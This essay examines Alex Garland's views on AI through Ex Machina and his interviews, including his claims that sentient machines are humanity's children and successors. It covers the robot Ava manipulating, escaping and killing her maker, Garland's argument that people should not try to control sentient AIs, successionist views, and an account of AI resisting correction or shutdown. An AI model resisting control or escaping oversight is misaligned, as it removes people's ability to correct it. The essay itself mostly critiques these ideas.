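# Alex Garland on the risks of AI and on machines as humanity's successors

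## Ex Machina and what Garland meant by being on the side of the machine

Alex Garland, born in London in 1970, is an English novelist, screenwriter and film director. His first novel, *The Beach* (1996), became a bestseller. He then wrote the screenplays for *28 Days Later*, *Sunshine*, *Never Let Me Go* and *Dredd*. In 2014 he directed his first film, *Ex Machina*, from his own script. It is about a programmer who has to decide whether a robot is conscious, and interviewers have asked Garland about artificial intelligence ever since. He thinks that conscious machines would be something like humanity's children, that they might outlive humanity, and that this would be good. He worries more about the people who run technology companies than about the machines.

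Garland has no training in AI. His degree is in art history, and in a March 2015 interview, Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI*, he called himself "a real layman" who could follow the principles of an argument but not the actual work of AI researchers. Most of his hopeful remarks concern sentient AI, meaning a machine with conscious experience. He pointed out that no such machine existed when he made the film, and told Engadget that Apple's assistant Siri had no sentience at all.

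### The story

Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan Bateman. Nathan lives there with Kyoko, a silent woman who waits on him. He has built Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body, and he wants Caleb to judge whether Ava is conscious. Nathan does not let Ava leave her glass-walled rooms. Over a series of interviews, Caleb grows attached to her. She can cause power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during one she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar. Caleb learns that Nathan plans to upgrade Ava after the test and wipe her memory. He finds footage of earlier female robots whom Nathan also held captive, and discovers that Kyoko is a robot too. He promises to help Ava escape.

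Nathan then explains that this was the real test. He had picked Caleb for his emotional profile, expecting him to attempt a rescue. Nathan says that Ava only pretended to like Caleb, and that her success in manipulating him demonstrates consciousness. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. Ava gets out, Kyoko stabs Nathan in the back, and Ava kills him. Ava asks Caleb to wait, repairs herself with parts and skin from the earlier robots, and leaves him behind a locked glass door, ignoring his pleas. She smiles on her way out, when she is alone. A helicopter that had come for Caleb takes her away, and she disappears into a city crowd.

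### Where the view came from

Garland traced his interest to the home computers of his childhood, a ZX81 and then a ZX Spectrum. He wrote programs that could answer three or four questions, and told Engadget that for a moment the machine seemed sentient, although he knew it was not because he had programmed it himself. Similarly, knowing how Ava works does not stop her from seeming alive to Caleb.

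Years later, Garland had a long argument with a friend whose main interest was neuroscience. The friend sided with the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks that consciousness involves something science does not yet understand, and that this will turn out to rule out sentient machines. In *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an April 2015 interview in Scientific American, Garland said he instinctively disliked this view and began reading about AI to keep up with his better-educated friend. He has never hidden that his conviction came before his arguments.

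The two of them got stuck on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. A sceptic about machines can argue that a computer might sort colours, talk about them and behave in every respect like a person who sees, yet feel nothing, so its behaviour could not show that it was conscious. Garland came to suspect that qualia "might not even exist". If they don't, a machine can't be missing them, and the objection fails. But anyone who rejects qualia needs another account of what separates a sentient machine from one that is merely clever.

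Garland found something like that account in a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), as Garland described it to Scientific American, treats consciousness as a physical matter and continues on that basis until it meets a "brick wall of metaphysics", which Shanahan does not expect to meet. Shanahan stresses a debt to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a Y Combinator podcast interview, *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), he explained that people normally treat others as fellow creatures because of how they behave, rather than working out that they are conscious. Caleb likewise talks to Ava and gradually begins to treat her as conscious, without assembling any proof. Shanahan would like to think that this strand of the film came from his book. The plot complicates this approach, because the behaviour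 that wins Caleb over is also what a skilled manipulator would produce.

Garland had the idea for the film while he was reading Shanahan and preparing *Dredd*. He told Motherboard in 2015 that he later rewrote much of the first draft, including both of the men, and that only the robot stayed the same. Garland first emailed Shanahan in 2013, according to Holmes in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*. By then the script was about 95 per cent complete, and Shanahan recalls correcting a few small phrases. Shanahan had told Smith much the same in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, saying that his main influence came through his book, before there was a screenplay. His role as adviser is therefore some evidence of the care Garland took with the science, but not an endorsement of Garland's opinions about the future of AI.

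Garland thought the science in *Sunshine* had been sloppy, so he sent the new script to a geneticist, a feminist and an AI researcher to check. He told reporters in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina* that he distrusted himself. One reader objected to the film's use of the Turing test because Caleb can see that Ava is a robot. In the test, a judge converses with a hidden machine, which passes if the judge takes it for a human. Garland responded by writing a speech about what comes after the Turing test. Ava would pass the ordinary version, so Nathan shows Caleb that she is a machine and asks whether he still feels that she is conscious.

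Shanahan admired this enough to name it the "Garland test". Garland told Engadget that passing the Turing test shows only that a machine can pass the Turing test. The Garland test has a similar limit, because passing it shows only that a person believes the machine is conscious, and the person may be wrong.

### "On the side of the machine"

Garland's best-known remark about the film comes from an interview with Michael O'Sullivan that the *New Zealand Herald* ran in 2015. They had been discussing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm a human. Garland disliked them because they preclude free will. He said that if a computer asked not to be switched off, and there was reason to think it had an emotional life, its owner would have an ethical problem. A sentient machine, he added, would probably need something close to human rights. O'Sullivan observed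 that *Ex Machina* dealt with themes that seem to be missing from many robot films. Garland replied that he had intended "to tell a story that is effectively on the side of the machine", and that the film was not a "moralising, cautionary tale".

"The machine" refers only to Ava, and Garland was describing what he had set out to do as a storyteller, though out of context the phrase can sound like a declaration for AI against humanity. He went on to explain that people may cut down a tree but not murder a human, because the rules they make about one another rest on the minds involved. His sympathy for Ava therefore depends on her being sentient and would not extend to a machine that only acted as if it were sentient.

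In April that year, he told NPR that the film's anxiety was "much more directed at the humans" and that he had made it "in defense of artificial intelligence", because he thought much of the current worry about AI was misplaced. That year he also told WIRED that it was "a pro-AI movie". The film supports this broader description only for sentient AI. Its ordinary technology is sinister. Nathan built Ava's mind from his search engine and data he gathered through people's phones.

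Garland was blunter with reporters in Toronto. Scene Creek quotes him as saying, "All I can say is I'm with Ava." He described the story from Ava's position inside the glass box, as one about a sentient creature with a frightening jailer who then meets the jailer's friend, who may or may not be trustworthy. He also accepted that other viewers would take a different view.

Garland built the film to bring viewers round to Ava's position gradually. Her machinery is visible from her first scene. The soundtrack gives her a pulse that resembles a heartbeat and what Garland described to NPR as a "slightly nursery" quality, meant to suggest innocence. Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, decided to avoid robotic movements and instead do a perfect version of what humans do, which looks slightly wrong because humans are not perfect. The camera stays mostly with Caleb, so the audience takes him for the hero.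 Garland told Motherboard that this was a deliberate set-up and that the machine is the protagonist.

These techniques work on the audience whatever is true of real machines. Viewers who come to believe that Ava has an inner life are responding to the work of a sound designer and a human actor, so they learn nothing about whether a real machine could have one. Garland partly conceded this to Engadget, saying that a film like his perhaps "doesn't help", since it encourages people to expect human-like AI and real AI probably won't be human-like.

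### Whether the film is a warning

Critics disagreed from the start about what sort of film this was. Interview Magazine's *Alex Garland* found "no cautionary tale" in it, whereas The Verge's *Machine anxiety* (2015) took it to mean that people are not ready for what comes next. In *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions* (2015), the critic Tasha Robinson suggested to Garland that he had made "ultimately a horror film", and he answered that "the horror is with people". Five years later, in Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, he complained that people saw Ava as "a cold bad robot" rather than as a sentient being whom others were treating unreasonably.

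Much in the film supports those viewers' reading. Ava conceals her aims, finds out what Caleb wants, and uses it. She gets past her maker's security, kills him, leaves Caleb trapped, where he will probably die, and walks undetected into the human population. She doesn't need to be wicked to do this. She only needs to be capable, to have a goal of her own, and to have access to a susceptible human who can let her out, which is why the story appeals to people who worry about controlling AI. The film also alludes to the atomic bomb. Its characters discuss Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the bomb, and its soundtrack includes "Enola Gay", a song named after the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima. Garland told Scientific American that the parallel was intentional and that there was "a latent danger in both".

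The reviewer for *Sight & Sound*, the magazine of the BFI (British Film Institute), included both readings in the February 2015 issue. The reviewer linked the film to Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, and closed by asking what would happen if beings like Ava "all gang up". But the reviewer also judged that Garland's sympathies lay with the android, and compared Nathan to H. G. Wells's Doctor Moreau, who experiments on his creatures without regard for their feelings until they turn on him. On that view, the violence comes from the captivity. Nathan has imprisoned one robot after another and is about to erase the latest, so his death looks more like part of an escape than an uprising.

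Garland went further in an interview with Scientific American. When the interviewer suggested that the film shows that people would be unable to control AIs, he said it meant instead that "you shouldn't be trying to control them", because sentient beings have rights. He was answering the ethical question of whether people would be entitled to control such a machine, which leaves open the factual question of whether they could. The answer to both may be no, which would be the most uncomfortable result, because people would have no right to confine the machine but could not safely release it.

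Ava's treatment of Caleb is the hardest part of the story to square with Garland's sympathies. Self-defence may justify killing Nathan, but Caleb had taken her side. In *Ghosting In The Shell*, the essayist aelkus (2021) agrees with Garland that the ending reveals Ava as the true lead, and compares the switch to the one in Hitchcock's *Psycho*. aelkus also points out that her intentions towards Caleb remain unclear. She asks him whether he will stay, he says yes, and the door closes. In Ava's defence, Caleb arrived as the guest of her jailer, and he knows what she is and could expose her. Garland defended her by telling Den of Geek that a being without empathy for you may still have it for somebody else, and that Ava "may well" feel it for Kyoko. But a powerful being that sympathises only with its own kind would not reassure anyone in Caleb's place. The film also offers only slight support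 for Garland's suggestion. The two robots meet before Kyoko attacks Nathan, but afterwards Ava looks briefly at Kyoko's body and leaves.

Garland's handling of the last scenes shows him steering the audience towards his view. In the screenplay, the film switches to Ava's perception as she speaks to the helicopter pilot, with no voices, only pulses and facial-recognition patterns. Garland shot this moment but dropped it because the test effects looked wrong and he thought it would have made Ava seem even colder. Shanahan regards the omission as very significant. He told Y Combinator that, with the scene included, Ava might still have been conscious, but viewers would have had to ask how alien she was.

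Garland kept the smile, though, against the advice of Shanahan, who found it too human. Garland takes it as proof that Ava is conscious. In remarks to *Entertainment Weekly* that appear in Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending*, he points out that she smiles when she is on her own: "So then, it must be conscious." Nobody is there to deceive, so the smile cannot be part of a deception. That is a fair clue in a story whose author decides what Ava is, but it would be a poor test of a real machine, which might have learned to produce human expressions whether or not anyone was watching. The smile also doesn't refute the view that the film is a warning, since conscious beings manipulate and kill too.

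Other critics think the argument about AI misses the point. One, writing in The Conversation, called the AI "incidental" to a story about men who want a perfect, subservient sex robot and fear a woman who fights back. A 2015 profile in the New Statesman said that Nathan imagines himself a god and Caleb imagines himself a knight to the rescue, and that neither considers that Ava might have thoughts of her own. InBetweenDrafts, on the film's tenth anniversary, described her as a survivor playing a rigged game. These readings fit Garland's remark to NPR that the film's anxiety is about the humans, and they explain Caleb's fate better than Garland's appeal to empathy does. But they are harder to reconcile with the description of the film as "a pro-AI movie". If Ava stands for women whom men have confined, the argument for freeing her is about women, and it applies to machines only if machines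 can be sentient, which the film takes as given.

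## Machines as children who outlive their parents

Garland thinks making a sentient machine, if one is possible, would be much like having a child. He said so in several interviews around the release of *Ex Machina*, and used the same comparison to explain why he would not mind machines outlasting humanity.

### The parent comparison

Garland gave his fullest account to Bray in *Alex Garland on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for Film4, one of the companies behind the film. He started from the fact that people create new minds all the time, since every consciousness exists because two others decided to bring it into the world, "or inadvertently did". People accept this without much alarm, so he could not see why a new mind in a machine should alarm them. If the machine's consciousness were of "the same kind that we have", he saw no meaningful difference between it and a child's. He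 thought it should therefore have the same rights, and that people should not fear it just because it was new.

Moving from a body to a machine in this way depends on the view that people are themselves machines. Garland told Interview Magazine that his instinctive answer to his sceptical friend was "because we are machines". If the brain is a physical system that produces consciousness, some other physical system might too. A sentient machine would then be possible in principle, but people might still be unable to build one, and Garland admitted that his friend "could easily be right".

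The comparison also depends on the machine being like us, and Garland repeatedly said it wouldn't be. He told Robinson that a self-aware machine would probably differ from people "in all sorts of different ways". He said people can see that a dog has some self-awareness without knowing what it is like to be a dog, and he expected AI to be similar. So when he says there is no meaningful difference between the machine and a child, he is describing a machine he doesn't expect to exist. He could reply that consciousness is what counts, however strange the mind. That would give the machine some moral standing, but people wouldn't know roughly what it will want, as they do with a child.

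Garland gave a more cautious version of this idea in an interview with Engadget. Asked whether superintelligence was something to worry about, he compared it to a child before birth, "an abstract thing until it arrives". This is a good reason not to assume either that the machine will be a monster or that it will be kind.

Garland concedes that parents can't know whether they are about to produce an Einstein or a Stalin. He told Engadget that human intelligence can be "fantastically dangerous" in someone with the life path and powers of Stalin or Pol Pot, and that an AI with too much power could also cause serious problems. He took this as an argument for checks and balances, not against AI. But Stalin needed many thousands of people to carry out his orders, and he grew old and died. A superintelligence might need no helpers and would not age, so it could do more harm than any person in history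 has. Garland was more careful when he told Motherboard that "some of the issues" around AI were no more complicated than those parents face, since others may be much more complicated.

### What people would owe a conscious machine

Bray asked whether a machine as sentient as a human should have human rights, and Garland found the question easy. He said that if rights depended on cleverness, stupid people would have fewer than smart people, which he called "a non-starter". In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film 'Ex Machina'*, he similarly said that people would have to give a conscious machine the rights and respect they give a conscious human.

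The argument about cleverness supports protecting a simple machine that is conscious. It also supports protecting humans from a brilliant one, because a superintelligence would have no greater claim than they do. Bray suggested that machines' lives might be worth more than humans', since machines could live longer and would have more to lose. She reports that Garland was enthusiastic about what long-lived machines could do, but ranking lives this way would contradict the equality he had just defended.

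His belief in machine rights put him at odds with some AI safety researchers. In January 2015 leading AI scientists met in Puerto Rico, and a letter followed. Garland summarised it to Scientific American as a promise to ensure that AIs do what people want. His reaction was "yeah—provided they're not self-aware". He was uncomfortable with the idea of a sentient being that exists to do somebody's bidding.

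Parents, though, do decide where a small child may go and what it may touch, and few people think this violates the child's rights. If making a sentient machine is like having a child, then its makers could restrict it for a time. Garland did not allow for this when he told Scientific American that people shouldn't be trying to control such machines. In his defence, parental control is supposed to benefit the child and to end when the child grows up, and a company that kept a conscious machine permanently at work could not justify its control in either way. The comparison supports temporary, accountable control and rules out ownership.

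The comparison with children is less helpful for working out which rights machines would have. In Garland's example, a machine asks not to be switched off. Switching off a human would kill them, but an owner might pause a machine, copy it and restart it a year later, and it is hard to say what the machine would have lost. Giving each machine one vote would also be unworkable if a machine could copy itself a million times. These difficulties suggest that "human rights" would be a poor description of conscious machines' rights, though they don't refute the claim that such machines would have rights.

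### Dying "on this rock"

Garland made his strongest statement about the distant future in an interview with WIRED in April 2015. Asked about Skynet, the military AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, he replied that humans are going to die on this planet and that AIs will survive "on our behalf", if people manage to create them. He called this "desirable" rather than problematic. WIRED went further in its headline, describing AI as humanity's last hope. Siegel (2015), in *Ex Machina's Director on why A.I. is humanity's last hope*, reposted the headline and the quotation on the robotics site Robohub on 8 April.

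Garland explained his reasoning in an interview that The Dissolve published the same day. When Robinson asked where he saw hope in *Ex Machina*, he answered that AIs might be more reasonable than people, and that they are "not distinct from us, they are a continuation". He said parents ask, almost more than anything, that their children outlive them and live at least as well. He expected a few people to die on Mars and the rest "on this rock", but AIs might be "all of us that survive" and might reach places that humans can't. He asked why anyone would want to be in the way of that, then admitted that it sounded "ridiculously long-term futurist".

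Garland dismissed the alternative, that humans might move elsewhere, when he spoke to Bray. He said people comfort themselves with stories like *Interstellar*, in which humanity finds another world after ruining this one, but "we're going to die in this solar system". He put the journey at 600,000 years and thought the travellers wouldn't survive it, and that if they did, they would evolve into another species on the way. His figure is loose, since Voyager 1, moving at about 17 kilometres a second, would take roughly 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. But even a trip of that length is hopeless for people in a spacecraft, whereas a machine might be able to shut down and wait.

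The remark about evolution is a bigger problem for Garland's argument than the arithmetic. He treats becoming another species as failing to survive, yet he counts machines as a continuation of us, though they would be far less like us than any biological descendants. He could reply that nothing recognisably human will reach another star in either case, so our successors need not be biological. But then he would have no reason not to count the evolved travellers as successors too.

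The same idea appears in *Ex Machina*. A row of masks in Nathan's house imitates the familiar picture of an ape turning into a man, and ends with Ava's face. Nathan predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as upright apes who were about to go extinct. Garland sounded gentler in his interview with O'Sullivan, where he called the creation of AI "a parental act". He said the child then leaves to lead its own life, and the parent has to stay behind.

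### The same question in 2020

Garland returned to the subject in March 2020 on the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, who asked whether he was sad about the possibility that an AI system "becomes our offspring and makes us obsolete". Garland said that humans are very experienced at creating new life forms and have learned a good deal about the dangers. He added that people could enforce rules in a machine that they can only teach to a child. He didn't say that humans would or should become obsolete.

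Fridman said that older generations are often sad about what the world has become. Garland replied that most parents nevertheless want a better life for their children. He said a future generation could be people, machines, or "a sort of cross pollinated version of the two", and that none of these made him anxious.

This is milder than what he had said five years earlier. He no longer described a world of machines without people as desirable, only as one of several futures that didn't worry him, some of which still included humans. Later in the conversation he took a different view of space. He said that if humanity has any long-term future, it lies in leaving the solar system. Space exploration excited him more than any other area of technology because it was "the one I want most to happen", and he described the stars as somewhere "we could get to as humans". He had recently visited Easter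 Island and thought about the people who first reached it by boat. He may still have thought a voyage to the stars very unlikely, even though he hoped for one. But his claim that machines will be our successors depends on humans being unable to leave the solar system, and in 2020 he was no longer telling people to give up hope of leaving.

### Outliving people and replacing them

Garland's comparison of machines to children who outlive their parents applies only if the machines don't cause humanity's extinction. If humanity dies out for some unrelated reason and conscious machines with good lives remain, that seems better than an empty planet. But WIRED asked about machines that kill people, as Skynet does. Those machines are more like a child who kills a parent to inherit the house, and Garland's answer doesn't address them.

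Garland may have wanted the questioner to imagine a future of machines without humans differently. People tend to assume it would come about through a massacre, and he offered another way it could happen. He had also told Robinson that people are wrong to expect AIs to be unreasonable. But the question was about a violent succession, and showing that a peaceful one is possible doesn't make a violent one less likely.

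Even a peaceful succession could deprive people of something they are entitled to keep. Garland asked Robinson why anyone would want to be in the way, as though objectors needed a special reason. The essay *Alignment and succession*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that people may defend themselves and their descendants simply because they want to go on living, even if someone has "proved" that a different future would be "more optimal". A reader objected that the staff of AI companies could use the same argument to justify protecting their own plans. This objection has some force against a general right to pursue one's own goals, but much less against a right not to be displaced, because a company's staff would still be alive if it didn't build a successor to humanity.

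Another problem with Garland's appeal to mortality is that humanity's eventual death is no reason to accept replacement this century. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If people waited another thousand years before creating their successors, they would use up a millionth of that time, and might learn how to do it safely.

Garland never said that he was thinking of the Sun, however. In his comment about *Interstellar*, he blames people for ruining their world, and a nuclear war or some other catastrophe could come at any time. Sentient machines would then be a kind of insurance against extinction, and it would make sense to have them early. But Garland also told Motherboard that AI has a "latent ability to destroy mankind", so hurrying to build it could bring extinction closer. And anyone who wanted machines as a backup for humanity would have no reason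 to put them in charge while humanity was still alive.

### Whether the machines would be our children

A human baby is born with a human body and human emotions, depends on adults for years, and grows up among other people of about the same strength. Its parents don't have to design any of this. Adoption shows that parents and children need not share genes, but an adopted child still has everything else described here. A machine would have only what its makers put into it or what it picked up in training.

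Garland's best answer is that upbringing matters more than origin. When Fridman asked what kind of world Ava would create as president, Garland described a 15-year-old who stabs someone after growing up with parents addicted to crystal meth. He said that learning about that childhood would change how people judged the teenager, and would also make them wary of the teenager becoming president. Nothing in the way Ava was built inclined her to be bad, but humans had imprisoned her from the start. Garland joked that he would prefer her to Boris Johnson, but he doubted that she would make a great president.

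In Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), ten years after the film, he made a related argument about people. He had been reading about research that followed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. He said the research found that nothing in soldiers' pasts predicted which of them would commit war crimes, but that certain conditions, such as comrades dying at random around them, made war crimes almost certain. He found this encouraging, because "if you create a reasonable environment, you will get reasonable people".

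The research is about humans, who already have the capacities that a good environment brings out. Whether kindness would do the same for a machine depends on how the machine works. Today's generative AI learns from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives it a kind of inheritance, but a system can learn to describe affection without feeling any. If a machine's character does depend on its upbringing, as Garland suggests, then a great deal depends on the technology companies that raise it, and he trusts them less than he trusts the machines.

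Garland assumes still more when he says "on our behalf". A machine survives on humanity's behalf only if it is conscious, and so able to benefit, or if it carries on things that humans value. Garland seems to have had the first condition in mind. He knew that ordinary AI existed in 2015, since he played video games against it, so when he said "if we manage to create them" he must have meant sentient machines. But nobody would know whether the machines were conscious. Garland himself told Fridman that people are quick to see sentience where there is none, and that someone could design a machine to seem conscious without being so. Humanity might therefore die out wrongly believing that the machines it left behind were conscious.

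Even if the machines were conscious, nothing else about humanity would be guaranteed to continue. Garland wants the child to be free to do its own thing, and a free machine might have no interest in music, friendship or the memory of its makers. Parents accept a version of this when they are glad that a son or daughter is flourishing in a life they would never have chosen. If that is all Garland means, he is claiming only that it would be good for somebody to be living well once humans are gone. That is hard to dispute, but it gives no reason to hasten the end of humanity.

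### Other writers on AI succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already called intelligent machines our children in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected them to work for people for a while and then leave to seek their fortunes, as grown children do, while their elderly parents faded away. Garland's image of the parent left behind is almost the same. But Moravec also described transferring a human mind into a machine, which might let a person join the successors. Garland told O'Sullivan that some people funding AI research openly hoped to do this, and that he was interested in something else. Nobody gets to live longer in his version, so he at least can't be suspected of wanting succession for his own sake.

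One current defender of the idea is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He discussed it in September 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode titled *Richard Sutton*. Web Directions' summary of the conversation, also titled *Richard Sutton*, says he considers the succession to digital intelligence inevitable and potentially good. In extracts from the episode, he calls it "a major transition" in the universe, from things that replicate to intelligence that people design, understand and can therefore change. Children are products of replication. Parents make them without knowing how a mind works, which is why Garland could say that people do it inadvertently. If Sutton is right that designed minds are something new, long experience of having children is a weaker guide to them than Garland supposes.

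The view now has an organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium of "AI successionists" that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. According to the article, the successionists think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world even if humanity then dies out. Garland shares some of their premises. He told Robinson that Ava "might be better than us", because she would understand her own motives, and he objects to controlling sentient machines. But he assumes that humanity will die out anyway, and has not proposed that it should step aside. His view of rights also counts against handing over the world, since a being better than us would still have no right to our place.

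*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a critical essay, argues that such ideas catch on because AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and people can relieve the pain by deciding that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. This fits Garland imperfectly. He told Fridman that he had never shared the fear of AI, so he had little of that pain to relieve. But extinction had occupied him for years. He told Scientific American that *Sunshine* was about its inevitability and grew from the idea of a man who is sent to save mankind and decides that it would be wrong to delay the end. Compared with that, the idea that machines will live on after us offers some consolation for dying out. It may also be true, but it doesn't protect people from being killed.

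## Why Garland is not afraid of AI, and which dangers Garland accepts

Garland accepts that AI could be dangerous. When Engadget asked him whether superintelligence was something to worry about, he said there were "legitimate reasons to be scared" of it. The website chose the wording of the interview's headline, in which he embraces "the rise of superintelligent AI". He told Scientific American that calling AIs potentially dangerous was "a statement of fact", and that he was only uncomfortable with "a blanket statement of alarm".

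In the Washington Free Beacon's *‘Ex Machina’*, Garland said he understood why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were anxious, but that he began from "a position of hope and interest". In NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015), he attributed much of the public's fear to "tech paranoia", people's feeling that their phones and laptops understood them while they did not understand the devices. He said AIs were not about to take over, "not at the moment at any rate", which limited his judgement to the technology of 2015.

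### The nuclear comparison

Garland told Engadget that he was "sort of green" in his outlook but also in favour of nuclear power, and that he saw superintelligence in the same way. He told Popular Science that nuclear power could destroy mankind, but that people developed it anyway and have survived because of "a system of checks and balances". He expected the same to happen with AI, and called his attitude "cautious optimism".

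This treats nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons as one technology, though their risks are very different. Reactors have had terrible accidents, but the damage was limited, and after Chernobyl engineers could study what had gone wrong and change their designs. A large nuclear war might leave nobody in a position to learn from it. Garland likes nuclear energy because of what reactors can do, but *Ex Machina* conveys danger through references to Oppenheimer and Hiroshima, which concern the bomb. His optimism is reasonable if the worst AI accident would be like Chernobyl, but if it would be like a nuclear war, people can't count on learning from their mistakes.

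Humanity has survived the bomb so far, but this is also weaker evidence that checks and balances work than it seems, because nobody would be left to consider the evidence if humanity had died out. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The checks and balances that day included the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, who guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

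AI would also be harder to police than nuclear weapons in some respects. Uranium enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, whereas anyone with the right hardware can copy software. A capable AI might even try to deceive inspectors, which a warhead doesn't do.

The comparison with nuclear power supports stricter control of AI than Garland's relaxed tone suggests, because regulators can refuse to license a reactor or shut one down. Garland told Popular Science that it was right to be cautious about AI, and perhaps even alarmist, "but not to the point where you stop doing it". He thought that people would end up making sentient machines if such machines were possible, so in an interview with Scientific American he said to "forget about the should or shouldn't" and deal with the consequences.

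Nuclear history doesn't support this. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although all three had been doing it for years. Even if somebody will eventually build a given machine, it matters whether people know how to make it safe by then. Checks and balances would also be of little use if they could never stop a project.

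Garland did see one obstacle to good oversight. He told Engadget that he had run into "a brick wall" of his own intellectual capacity while reading about AI, and that for many people, himself included, much of the subject becomes a matter of faith. This troubled him because people can't work out the ethics of something they don't understand. His example was a recent, widely reported claim that a machine had passed the Turing test, which he thought was ridiculous. The public will struggle to hold anyone to account for AI if it can't tell real advances from fake ones.

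### Killer drones and human-like minds

Garland described only one specific danger to Engadget, a military one. He said superintelligences could be a problem "if they're controlling drones and making kill decisions over humans". Moments later he said he found nothing "necessarily frightening" in the idea of an AI with a human-like consciousness.

The first danger doesn't depend on sentience, because a drone controller can find a target and fire without feeling anything. Garland can therefore worry about non-sentient AI without fearing sentient machines. He told Interview Magazine that "where sentient machines are concerned" he did not share the public's anxiety, and that he saw a new kind of consciousness as a progression of our existence.

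But a conscious machine could control drones too. The drone is frightening because somebody has given it the power to kill, and sentience wouldn't take that power away. Garland seems to accept this when he says that any kind of AI might cause serious problems if it has too much power.

Garland was more relaxed about civilian uses. He told Scientific American it was plausible that an AI running Britain's National Health Service could do a very good job of allocating drugs and money, free from certain political pressures. Such a system would also decide who lives and who dies. But unlike the target of a missile, a patient can appeal against a decision, and a newspaper can investigate a pattern of refusals. On this view, an AI's power is tolerable as long as people can find and reverse its mistakes.

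A bigger problem with Garland's reassurance about human-like machines is that he expected real AIs to be unlike humans. All he could tell Engadget about such AIs was that "we don't really know". He also admitted, when he brought up Stalin, that a human-like mind is not necessarily safe.

Garland sometimes treated the strangeness of machines as a reason for hope. He told Robinson that Ava "would just be able to tell you" why she was angry or scared. A machine that could explain its own motives would be much easier to supervise than a person, provided it told the truth, but Ava deceives Caleb even though she can explain herself.

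### What Garland told Fridman

By March 2020 Garland sounded calmer still. On Fridman's podcast he said it fascinated him that some people "seem terrified" of AI while also pursuing it, and added: "I've never shared that fear about AI personally." Fridman then raised existential risk, the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control of the future, and Garland gave two reasons for not being anxious. First, he said humanity's long experience of creating new life had taught people to put checks and balances into their governments. Second, he said people could enforce rules in a machine, whereas with humans "some of us then live by those rules and some don't".

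This is consistent with what he said in 2015, because a person can believe there are good reasons to fear something and still not feel afraid. He called his view "just where I am on that anxiety spectrum", which describes his temperament and isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

The first reason relies on newcomers to a society being about as strong as everyone else and needing other people to live, which might not be true of AI. If a human newcomer turns violent, the others can imprison him because they outnumber him. Constitutional checks work in a similar way, since each branch of government has enough power to obstruct the others. A superintelligence might be stronger than all the people trying to restrain it, and then their experience of restraining each other would be of little use. The best reply on Garland's behalf is that machines could restrain machines. Companies already use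 one AI to watch another, but if both come from the same developer, they may have the same faults.

Later in the conversation, Garland also limited his claim, saying he didn't get anxious about AI, "or at least AIs that have" some sort of relationship with humans, because those were the ones people were well equipped to deal with. He did not explain what would count as a relationship, but his claim does not cover an AI that is indifferent to people.

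### Enforced rules and Asimov's laws

Garland's second reason for not worrying about AI, given in 2020, is that people could make a machine obey rules. This is in tension with what he told O'Sullivan in 2015, when he objected that Asimov's laws of robotics "preclude free will".

The two statements concern the same machines. In the 2020 conversation, Fridman asked about an AI that becomes "our offspring", and Garland answered by talking about new life forms. He was offering enforced rules as a comfort about machines whose freedom he had defended. The statements would be compatible if the rules applied only to non-sentient machines, while sentient ones had freedom and rights. That would be a sensible policy, and it agrees with Garland's remark to Scientific American that people shouldn't try to control sentient AIs, but it doesn't fit what he told Fridman.

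Later in the same podcast, Garland said that the universe is deterministic and that he could not see how free will fits into it. He considers free will an illusion, though a useful one. This complicates his objection to Asimov's laws, because they can't take free will away from a robot if nobody has any. In 2015 he had told O'Sullivan that one could debate whether humans have free will but "we certainly think we have it". His objection could therefore be that the laws would deny a machine the experience of choosing for itself, which humans do have.

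That version of the objection applies only to rules that restrain a robot from doing what it wants, such as by stopping its arm when it tries to hit someone. A robot with no wish to hit anyone is like a decent person, who doesn't feel less free because murder never tempts him. Garland's two statements are compatible if enforcing a rule means giving the machine good desires, though he never put it that way and "enforce" would be an odd word for it.

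This solution also turns a moral question into an engineering one. Giving a machine the right desires is much harder than putting a lock on it. Asimov knew that rules are hard to get right, and in many of his robot stories the laws produce results nobody wanted. Locks can also fail, as when Ava gets past Nathan's by persuading Caleb to help her.

### Danger without malice

The case for taking existential risk from AI seriously requires only a very capable system whose goal differs slightly from what its makers intended. The system doesn't have to hate people or be conscious. Whatever its goal is, more money, computing power and influence will make it easier to achieve, and the system will fail if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even if nobody programmed it to do either. If it also plans and persuades better than humans, they may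 not be able to stop it. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that is given the task of making paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

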